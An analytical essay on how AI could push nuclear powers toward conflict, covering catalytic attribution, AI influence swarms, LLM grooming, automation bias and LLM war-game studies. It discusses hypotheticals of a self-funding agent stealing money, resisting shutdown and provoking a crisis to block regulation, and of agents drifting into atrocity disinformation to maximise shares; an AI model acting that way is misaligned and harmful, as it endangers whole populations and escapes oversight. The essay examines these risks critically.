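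To prove its innocence, an accused state would have to show that none of its agencies, contractors or volunteers was involved. Opening its secret files might do this, but it would also reveal its other operations. In practice, the state only needs to raise enough doubt about the accusation, and the victim can often check for itself. The US government accepted in 2021 that the Russian government was not behind the Colonial Pipeline attack because the FBI had reached that conclusion. Spies inside a rival's networks can also learn that the rival is as puzzled as everyone else. Such intrusions cause alarm when the rival discovers them, but they can also prevent a false accusation.

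The theory deals least well with a victim who acts in haste. Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis expect the worst of their opponent and are less likely to insist on a thorough investigation, especially if they plan to launch on warning. His scenarios are fictional, and he describes what could keep them from playing out. Other AI tools might expose a forgery before it does much damage, or the accused state might reassure the victim through a private channel.

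A hasty response leads to further escalation only if the rival fights back. A government that knows it is innocent may see the response as unprovoked aggression, as happens in Johnson's scenario, or it may realise that someone has deceived its opponent and hold back.

### An agent as the third party

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (September 2026), the nuclear-weapons analyst Ankit Panda suggests that the third party could be an AI agent with no human owner. Panda uses the term "self-sovereign AI" for a system that makes enough money to pay for the computers it runs on, perhaps by doing small paid jobs or stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Such a system would be much harder to switch off than one in a known data centre, and it could cause trouble without access to nuclear weapons or their control systems.

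In some of his scenarios the agent breaks into sensitive networks, or hires criminals or a militia to start violence on a disputed border between nuclear powers. In others it fabricates evidence or sends false messages in a crisis. In one scenario, two nuclear powers are competing to regulate AI and computing, and an agent that depends on the affected infrastructure provokes a crisis between them to protect itself.

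All of this is conjecture, and Panda presents it as a possibility that deserves theoretical attention. No publicly known agent has supported itself in this way, and in 2026 Mythos 5 could not raise enough money for a phone number. The motive is also doubtful. An agent that relies on data centres and electricity would lose both in a nuclear war, and Panda accepts that a reasonably well-aligned agent should not want such a war. In the regulation scenario, the agent would have to understand international politics well enough to expect a useful crisis rather than a joint effort by both governments to shut it down.

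More believably, an agent seeking money, with no political plan behind it, could enter a sensitive network during a crisis and alarm a government, even if it had no information about the crisis. But ransomware gangs already rob organisations across borders, and governments have generally treated them as criminals. The Colonial Pipeline attack cut off fuel to part of the United States, yet the American president did not blame the Russian state.

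Panda's best point is that once the agent is discovered, a frightened government without conclusive evidence may believe that its adversary controls it. Any stray agent could raise this suspicion, whether or not it funds itself, but the suspicion would be harder to clear up if the agent had no owner. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, Biden could ask Moscow to act against people living in Russia, whereas with an ownerless agent there would be nobody to arrest and no company to explain what the agent had been told to do. There would still be payment records and rented servers. The accused government could offer to help trace them, and a refusal would also be informative.

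Panda's scenarios also require the victim to feel pressure to respond quickly, which theft seldom creates. Border violence is more likely to create it. Modern War Institute cites the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, to which cross-border terrorist attacks contributed. Militants paid by an AI agent might not know who they were working for, so capturing them would not help much in identifying who was behind an attack. But the agent would have to find, persuade and pay them without attracting the attention of two intelligence services, which is hard even for a human organisation.

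### How long can a government wait?

Real investigations are the main evidence against a catalytic war. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq while they were already preparing to attack it, but they kept investigating for three weeks and found the teenagers. The Olympic forgery briefly fooled some analysts but did not lead to any reprisal against North Korea. A government usually loses little by waiting, because the damage is done and the evidence is still there the next week. A third party therefore has to keep its deception going through weeks of work by security companies and intelligence services, and the people behind Olympic Destroyer made a mistake on the first day.

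Governments may also know who was responsible long before they say so publicly. Intercepted messages and human informants can show who gave the orders, which malicious code rarely does. Cisco Talos points out that organisations with such evidence are the least likely to share it, because sharing could expose their sources. The 32 months before the Olympic indictment are therefore a poor measure of how long Washington needed to identify the attackers. But a government that keeps its evidence secret may be unable to convince its allies or the accused, even when it has identified the attacker correctly.

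In a crisis, the victim does not have this time if waiting could leave it unable to respond. A leader who plans to launch before enemy missiles land cannot wait three weeks for a report, but one with secure second-strike forces can. An election campaign can also shorten the time a leader has, as it may have for President Johnson after the false reports from the Gulf of Tonkin.

Many crisis decisions do not require attribution. A government can raise its alert level, disperse its missiles or cut its network links on suspicion alone, and its rival can see each of these steps. Military operations also continue on their own schedule during an investigation. During the 1998 intrusions, which three teenagers carried out, the US Pacific Command told its staff not to trust even traffic from American military and government addresses without checking it. If fighting with Iraq had begun that month,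 American officers would have entered it doubting their own logistics data and wrongly suspecting Iraq of the intrusions.

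## Can autonomous influence operations push governments into a conflict?

In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq even though nobody was trying to make them do so. An influence operation tries to create such beliefs on purpose, among the public or among leaders. No publicly known automated campaign has led a government to use force, and most of the campaigns AI companies have exposed reached few people. But in 2016 a fabricated news story led a Pakistani minister to remind Israel that Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and in 2017 four governments blockaded Qatar after hackers published false quotations from its ruler. Neither forgery needed much skill, and an AI agent could now produce thousands like them.

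### How much of the loop runs by itself?

Suppose country A wants people in country B to oppose a naval exercise. Its AI agent writes thirty messages, posts them from two hundred fake accounts, and counts the replies and shares. It then drops the messages that people ignored, writes new versions of the successful ones, and repeats the process, without anyone in A having to read any of the messages.

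*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to responses in real time. By this definition, the agents also need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Investigators found older networks of automated accounts because they posted similar messages on similar schedules, but agents in a swarm could each have their own slang and posting habits.

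Operators have already automated several stages of influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts. Claude decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, according to the client's political aims. It also wrote replies in each persona's native language, and the service ran at least four campaigns, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, examines an AI-run network from the 2024 American election, with at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, probably Chinese, who asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms.

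There is much less evidence that agents measure the response to a campaign and change it without a person. In one Russian operation, an operator repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise activity on a dozen Telegram channels, which suggests that a person was still reading the results. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credibility while models supply volume and translation. Google reported in May 2026 that it had seen no breakthroughs from attempts to use its models for influence operations.

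These findings describe what operators have done, and newer models could probably do more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports only one misuse case involving the company's strongest classes of model, and that case did not involve influence operations. Some operators also run models on their own computers, as OpenAI learned from a Chinese user's work reports.

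### How many people did the campaigns reach?

The best recent figures come from two OpenAI reports published in 2026, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August).

| Campaign | What the operators did with ChatGPT | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rybar, a Russian network | Wrote batches of short comments for accounts on X and Telegram | Between 57 and more than 150,000 views for tweets from one batch |
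| Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Edited status reports, after ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign | At most 4 views for a YouTube video and 108 for a cartoon |
| Pro-Russian articles for African readers | Wrote articles and Facebook posts | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page, but several news sites published the articles |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank promoted from Russia | Wrote posts advertising the institute's website | Few views for most posts, and 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel |

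The Rybar tweets show that a message's reach depended on the audience an account already had. A model can write messages for almost nothing but can't supply that audience as easily. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six accounts each posted one of them. The most successful account had more than 600,000 followers, about 725 times as many as the least successful, which had 827. Its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views.

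The Chinese campaign was part of a wider effort that, according to the user's reports, involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. In November 2025, after becoming prime minister, Takaichi suggested that Japan could offer military assistance if China attacked Taiwan. The campaign's accounts attacked her for this too, during a real dispute between the two governments, but hardly anyone noticed. By the operators' count, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

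An operation can also reach an audience that someone else has built. The African campaign had little success on social media, but its invented author, "Manuel Godsin", got articles into established news outlets. The Burke Institute had the same aim. It claimed on its website to have famous experts and published an index that flattered Russia, and investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked were copied from elsewhere. A reader who trusts a news site or an institute may never see the operation's fake accounts.

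AI companies can report only the influence campaigns they catch, and the best-hidden ones may have been more effective. But a campaign that roused a whole country would be hard to hide because its posts would be visible.

### When backing down costs too much

If a campaign did anger a large part of the public, it could make a crisis harder to end. Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a threat and then backing down. James Fearon introduced the idea in 1994 to explain why a public threat can be more believable than a private one. The risk of that damage can also leave a leader with no easy way to end a crisis.

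Suppose a leader rates the harm from backing down at 10 and the harm from war at 100. He thinks there is an 80% chance that his opponent will give way if he stands firm. Standing firm has an expected harm of 20, so he backs down. If an influence campaign enrages voters and raises the harm from backing down to 25, he stands firm. But the opponent may be under similar pressure. If that pressure cuts the opponent's chance of giving way from 80% to 50%, standing firm has an expected harm of 50, and the first leader should back down after all. He will do so only if he knows how angry the other country's public is. The danger is therefore greatest when both leaders are under pressure from their own publics and each underestimates the pressure on the other.

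Experiments support the claim that leaders lose public approval when they back down from a threat. The political scientist Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president who threatened to use force against an invader and then did nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher than for a president who had stayed out from the start. The historical evidence is weaker. Marc Trachtenberg studied about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that these "audience costs" decided them. Leaders often avoid specific threats or find a way to present a retreat as a success.

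The Ems telegram of 1870 is perhaps the best historical evidence that an influence operation can push governments into a conflict. The Prussian king had politely refused a French demand, and his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, shortened the account of the exchange so that it read like an insult. He gave it to the press, crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared war within a week. But Bismarck wanted the war, and several French ministers were ready to fight one. The doctored text helped bring the war about, but the decision to fight remained with the two governments.

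Governments can also calm their own publics. China allowed angry protests after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but it held protesters back and negotiated after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

The conditions for influence operations to escalate a conflict were all present when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. Both countries had nuclear weapons, their publics were furious, and there was a great deal of false news. Gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April, and India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May. Over the next two nights, Indian television channels falsely reported that the Indian navy had attacked Karachi and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest. A forged video of a Pakistani military spokesman appearing to admit the loss of two aircraft had hundreds of thousands of views, and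 some Indian news outlets repeated it. Social media users on both sides passed off scenes from a video game as combat.

India had decided to strike in response to a real massacre, before most of the false reports appeared. The two governments agreed to stop on 10 May, while the reports were still spreading, and there is no good evidence that they prolonged the fighting. They may have made it easier to stop, because many people in each country believed their side had won. A campaign of invented defeats or atrocities would probably have made stopping harder.

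A leader can also misjudge how angry the public is. Schroeder and colleagues warn in their study of African countries that journalists and officials who treat social media as a measure of opinion may mistake a synthetic consensus for the nation's view. In the region they discuss, only 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, but those online include many of the politicians, civil servants and journalists who set the national agenda. A small campaign could therefore reach the people who tell a president what the country thinks, and he might fear public anger that few people feel. Opinion polls, party officials and ordinary conversation would correct him, though there may be no time for a poll in a fast crisis.

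### When an official believes a forgery

A forgery can draw a response from a government by convincing one official, even if it reaches few other people. In December 2016 a little-known website, AWD News, published a false story that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post in May. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said publicly that the report was entirely false.

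Here the falsehood led a member of a government, Asif, to write a message he would otherwise have had no reason to write. It changed only what he said, though, and neither country is known to have moved any forces. The two countries had no military crisis under way, and Israel could clear up the matter within a day because the supposed author of the threat could deny it. A denial might have been less convincing during a crisis.

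A much larger crisis followed the hack of Qatar's state news agency, but it is harder to say how much of it the hack caused. On 24 May 2017 the agency's website carried false quotations in which the emir praised Iran and Hamas and doubted that President Trump would stay in office for long. Qatar said within hours that hackers were responsible, but Saudi and Emirati media continued to report the quotations as genuine. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their land, sea and air links with it. The dispute lasted until January 2021.

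Three of those governments had already withdrawn their ambassadors in 2014 over similar complaints, including Qatar's support for the Muslim Brotherhood. American intelligence officials told the *Washington Post* that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, at least one of the governments knew the quotations were false and used them as a pretext. The forgery may have affected the timing of the blockade and public support for it, but it probably did not deceive the people who ordered the blockade. A third party that wanted a conflict could try the same trick, but it would be more likely to succeed where governments were already looking for an excuse.

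The wars with Iran fit this pattern. When Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025, a fake video of an explosion at its gate spread online at about the same time, and several news organisations used it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later linked the video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts and thought that an Israeli agency or contractor was probably behind it. Because Israel had in fact bombed the prison, Iranian leaders who believed the video were not misled about whether an attack had occurred.

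Forged images and videos also circulated in the war of 2026. The war began with a planned attack, so forged scenes of the fighting cannot have caused it. They could have influenced later decisions, such as the ceasefire in April, but there is no public evidence that they did. The forgeries are getting better. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report on Google's findings of September 2026, describes Iranian operators who used language models to write detailed instructions for image generators. The instructions specified studio lighting, camera angles and skin texture to make invented people look real.

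Most of these governments had their own ways of finding out the truth. A general, for example, can ask a pilot whether a base still exists. Machines and traders that react to headlines don't always check them first. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell sharply before recovering within minutes. A president wouldn't order a strike because of one tweet, but might after receiving a forged recording of an enemy order, especially if he already expected an attack.

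Good forgeries also make true messages less believable. Kempkey and colleagues argue that disinformation and synthetic media damage the shared facts that communication in a crisis depends on, although better ways to verify messages could limit the damage. If A's president records a sincere appeal for calm, B's advisers have to consider whether it is real. A secure hotline avoids some of this problem because the two sides can agree in advance how to recognise each other, a protection that public statements lack.

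### False material in the sources

False material can also reach officials indirectly, through the sources that analysts and AI tools consult. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, copies articles across hundreds of web addresses. Few people visit the sites, which are awkward to use, so Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network is aimed at the programs that collect text for language models. This tactic is known as "LLM grooming".

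This could work in two ways. In the slower one, a developer trains its next model on the articles, and the model learns the false claims. In the faster one, which could matter within hours of an incident, a chatbot finds one of the articles while searching the web to answer a question.

Estimates of the effect vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In a later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues examined 416 answers from four chatbots and found that about 5% repeated a false claim and 8% referred to the network. The references mostly came up on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had not covered, so they blamed gaps in the available information more than deliberate grooming.

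If they are right, the risk is low for well-known subjects but rises at the start of a crisis. In the first hour after an explosion at a remote border post, an agent can publish fifty false articles, possibly before any reliable one appears. An official who asks an AI tool what happened could receive a summary of the false articles, and a colleague who checks with another tool could receive the same summary. The official might not believe either answer, but the two would look like independent confirmation, as the four screens did in 1979, even though both came from one source.

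No government is publicly known to have acted on false information spread by an autonomous influence operation. Intelligence services also have satellites, intercepted messages and informants, which don't depend on the web. But people believe false information even without any AI involved. A few days after the ceasefire of May 2025, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had called his country's air force the king of the skies. The front page he was citing was a forgery that had circulated online. His error did little harm because the fighting was over.

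### What do persuasion experiments show?

AI systems are now very persuasive in experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a larger 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults each discuss political questions with one of 19 models. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

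*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show a change in behaviour, which survey answers would not.

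A study of Russian propaganda on Twitter in 2016 detected no effect on opinions or voting. Gregory Eady and colleagues matched the survey answers of about 1,500 Americans with the tweets that had appeared in their feeds, including posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that employed people to pose as Americans online. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's posts. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so it may not have failed completely. They think AI could remove some of its limits, since human writers are slow and expensive.

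The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments start with an attentive audience, which propaganda usually fails to get. Researchers recruit or pay people to focus on the material for several minutes, and nobody argues for the other side. If 1% of a population had a conversation that moved each person by 16 points, average opinion would move by 0.16 points. A rival campaign, or an article exposing the operation, could cancel even that.

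A change in public opinion is also several steps away from a decision to use force. A leader has to notice the change, expect it to last and care about it more than about the risk of war. Ministers and generals have their own information and may object. People in the experiment could decide on their own to give money, but no single reader of a message can order an invasion.

This comparison may still understate the danger in a crisis. Americans in 2016 had long held views about their parties, but hardly anyone has a fixed opinion about a collision at sea that happened this morning, so the first convincing story might have more effect than an election advert. An operation that targets a few hundred officials, journalists and aides also does not need to move national opinion. An agent that argues better than a debating champion could spend weeks corresponding privately with one adviser. None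 of the studies tested anything like that, and a president's adviser would probably be more suspicious of strangers than most participants in an experiment.

The same ability could help calm a crisis, since the first of these experiments used it to reduce false beliefs. But Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones. Honest operators can't impersonate people or invent stories, and social media often rewards outrage, fear and group loyalty more than careful corrections.

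### An agent that learns to inflame

That preference for outrage could lead an agent to act in ways its sponsor did not intend. Rickli and Knappe explain that agents can learn from rewards and penalties, and an influence agent needs some measure of success. Changes in foreign policy are slow and hard to trace to a particular post. Likes and shares are available within minutes, so an operator would be tempted to measure those instead.

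Suppose A's government wants more sympathy abroad for its claim to a disputed island, and tells an agent to get as many shares as possible. At first, 5% of the agent's posts accuse B's soldiers of atrocities and the rest discuss old maps. Each hour, the agent divides its next posts between the two kinds in proportion to the total shares each kind received. If each atrocity post gets twice as many shares as a map post, atrocity posts make up 63% of the output after five hours and 98% after ten. Nobody in A chose a campaign about atrocities; it resulted from the instruction to maximize shares.

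Experiments suggest that even a mild reward for popularity can lead language models to produce much more disinformation. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In the social media test, training raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so real people might respond differently. The trained models were small, and the study was not about war.

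As with the power company, the result would usually count as inadvertent escalation, or as accidental escalation if A's officials had forbidden stories about atrocities. B's government could not tell from the posts which of the two it was.

Two such agents could also provoke each other. If B has an agent too, it can react to A's atrocity stories, and its angry replies are popular material for A's agent. Each side's output would become more hostile without either government deciding on it, as in Richardson's equations when reactions are stronger than restraint. But the restraints here are considerable. Platforms remove accounts, people lose interest, and two groups of fake accounts may mostly reply to each other without a real audience. The exchange would need real followers before it could put pressure on a leader.

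B's intelligence service might be watching even if the public was not. States sometimes use propaganda to prepare for war. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its leaders accused Ukraine of genocide, and American officials warned that Moscow was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext. B's analysts would have good reason to treat a sudden rise in atrocity stories from A as a warning sign, much as they would hidden code in a port's network. If the rise came from an AI agent trying to get its posts shared, the analysts would infer a plan that A's leaders did not have.

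State A's leaders could then find it hard to reassure State B. Their ambassador might promise restraint while their agent kept posting accusations of murder against B's army, because nobody had updated its instructions to reflect the negotiations. B would have to decide whether the ambassador or the agent reflected the government's intentions. Switching off the agent would stop its own accounts, but the real people who believed its stories would go on sharing them.

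## How do AI tools that advise governments affect decisions in a crisis?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong because an analyst had asked a chatbot a question and believed its false answer. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone planted false material for the chatbot to find.

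Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of the incident. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave the chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

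The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because a claim in the usual format looks as if people have already checked it, while the same claim in a chat window looks like something to check. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that American agencies use different tools under different safety standards and have no common standard for verifying their output. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a plan to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI, including for classified work.

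CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions and had not replied to Engadget when it published *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The Straits Times and Engadget repeat CNN's account, so they do not independently confirm it.

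One of the sources said the false report "almost started a war". That is possible, but an older case suggests war was not the most likely outcome. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but nobody fired a shot. But China had agreed to that search, while an armed boarding during a regional war could have led to deaths. Even then, war would have required several more decisions by both governments. Like the air strikes after the Gulf of Tonkin report, the boarding would have been a deliberate act based on something that had not happened.

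### Why people accept a machine's answer

The usual explanation for mistakes like the analyst's is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who did a monitoring task alone outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

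The American Patriot air-defence system shows how misplaced trust in an automated system can kill people. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Trust was only part of the problem, since the Tornado's identification signal had apparently failed. But having a person in the loop did not prevent the loss of the Tornado, because that person accepted the system's wrong classification.

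Another of Horowitz's examples, the 2009 Air France crash, is weaker. He says the pilots trusted the autopilot over their own judgement, but the official French investigation found that the autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and that the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. The crash better illustrates the danger that people who rely on a machine will lose practice at doing the job themselves. An analyst who always lets a chatbot read cargo manifests may eventually be unable to spot a bad reading.

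In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After answering, some received advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot.

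The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their choices. A military headquarters, by contrast, has trained staff and procedures for checking. The result is still a reason to worry about how quickly governments are adopting these tools. A plan to give AI to three million people will create many users with a little knowledge of it, at least for the first few years.

Even an accurate tool can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm if what it looks for is rare. Suppose analysts use a chatbot to check the cargo manifests of 10,000 ships, one of which is carrying nuclear components. The chatbot flags that ship, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The analysts then have about 101 suspicious ships, and only one is carrying nuclear components. The chatbot classified 99% of the manifests correctly, so its users have good reason to trust it in general, but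 each ship it flags has only a 1% chance of being the right one.

### From too much trust to too little

Horowitz expects automation bias to change over time. He divides the adoption of a new military technology into three periods. At first, people think the technology works better than it does, and the bias is at its worst. After disappointments or accidents, they trust it less than they should, even though it has kept improving. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do, which he calls calibration.

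Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous for strategic stability. A military might rely too heavily on an algorithm that watches for missile launches, or take risks in a crisis because it believes AI surveillance has given it an advantage. In the second period, officers might ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz compares this to the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though faster-firing ones were available. He also cites a survey in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

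He accepts that some technologies do not follow this course. People's expectations of DVD players, for example, rose steadily as the players improved. Different organisations can be in different periods at the same time, and an early accident may turn a bureaucracy against a technology. A little distrust could even be useful in missile warning by protecting against automation bias. This agrees with Podvig's view that Soviet crews benefited from knowing how unreliable their equipment was.

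The ship report fits the first period, and publicity about it could push some offices into the second. An officer who remembers the report might dismiss a correct AI warning about another ship.

It is less clear whether users will ever learn how far to trust chatbots. Soldiers can learn a rifle's limits because it works the same way every year, but developers replace their models every few months, and the new one may fail in different ways. Horowitz also limits his argument to algorithms designed for one task, whereas a chatbot does many tasks, some much better than others. The analyst may have learned that the chatbot was good at formatting reports and assumed that it was equally good at identifying cargo.

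### Which states will take risks with AI?

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second-strike capability will be more careful about using AI in their nuclear forces. If a government expects enough of its missiles to survive an attack, it gains little from a system that reacts faster but might fail. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes may accept that risk to make retaliation more certain.

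The available evidence mostly fits the idea that states that see themselves as militarily weaker are more drawn to automating their nuclear weapons. American policy in 2022 was to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2016, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21. Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional war, has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, though experts dispute how close it is to deployment. Horowitz expects North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

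The Soviet Union had already built a system, Perimeter, on similar reasoning. By most accounts, it would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

Russia does not fit the theory neatly, because its large arsenal gives it a second-strike capability that North Korea lacks. Horowitz explains this by pointing to Russia's conventional weakness, which makes it likely to depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The type of government may matter too. A dictator who distrusts his officers might want fewer people between himself and a launch, but he might also be reluctant to hand any power to a machine. Horowitz says that only evidence from the coming years can settle the question.

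AI could also reduce the confidence on which Horowitz's prediction depends. Drones and algorithms might track mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might follow submarines through narrow waters. A state that feared such tracking could automate more of its own forces. Horowitz doubts it will work well enough to make a first strike attractive. An attacker would have to follow every launcher across a large country at once, and the launchers could move while the attacker's missiles were in flight. But a frightened government might act on what it believes AI can do, whether or not the tracking works.

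The ship report shows one way AI can influence a crisis even in a country with very secure nuclear forces. This is consistent with the prediction, which concerns the nuclear forces themselves. American leaders have debated for years whether to give AI a role in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A chatbot that helps write an intelligence report may get much less scrutiny because it does not look like part of that decision.

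### Does AI leave leaders less time or more?

Militaries want AI partly because it lets them act before an enemy can react. Horowitz argues that if leaders expect to lose a conventional war within hours, they may fear having no time for a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning, or let junior commanders launch without further orders. Hurried people also rely more on quick intuition, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted with slower, deliberate reasoning.

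But AI could also give leaders more time, by detecting an attack sooner. Suppose a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. Officers need six minutes to detect and confirm the launch, and an order to retaliate takes four minutes to carry out, so the leader has five minutes to decide. If an AI tool cuts detection and confirmation to two minutes, the leader has nine. A rival could cancel this gain with a missile that arrives in 11 minutes, which would leave the leader five minutes again.

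The extra time helps less if the warnings are less reliable. Developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they have to train the algorithm on simulated ones, and it may then make unpredictable errors on data unlike the simulations. If the tool doubles serious false alarms from two a year to four, it makes war less likely only if the extra time cuts the chance of acting on each alarm by more than half. The extra time might do that if an officer used it to question the computer's warning, as Petrov did in 1983, but it would not if the military had removed such officers because it trusted the tool.

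More time to decide may also bring more messages. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin examined the limits of human judgement in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020). Slovic's research suggests that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk, and that under pressure they often choose whatever serves the goal that is easiest to justify, such as national security. Another hundred reports would not help a leader under that pressure. An AI summary could help by reducing them to a page, but the model would then determine what the leader does not see. If it left out a sentence saying that the evidence was weak, the summary would reduce the leader's overload but mislead them about the strength of the evidence.

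The boarding of the Chinese ship had no such deadline. A cargo ship moves slowly, and American forces could have followed it while analysts checked the manifest, as they followed the *Yinhe*. Faster detection adds little in such cases because there is already enough time to check, provided someone uses it.

### The first war games with language models

A chatbot can mislead a leader about the facts or recommend a bad course of action. Researchers have tested the second risk by letting language models make decisions in simulated crises.

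*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models in simulations with eight fictional countries. In each run, copies of one model controlled all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack. The runs began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most dangerous, and its stated reason for using nuclear weapons was sometimes that its country had them.

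That study had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have chosen differently. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams facing the same choices. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference to the models' choices. A government could therefore learn little from asking such a model how a particular foreign leader would behave.

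Later work suggests that the choice of model and its instructions greatly affect the advice. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more often than others. The models also often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) returned to Rivera's game and substantially reduced escalation with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make. They concluded that calls to keep these models out of national security work were premature.

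These studies tested models that are now old, so their results are mostly useful as a history of how researchers learned to test the problem.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

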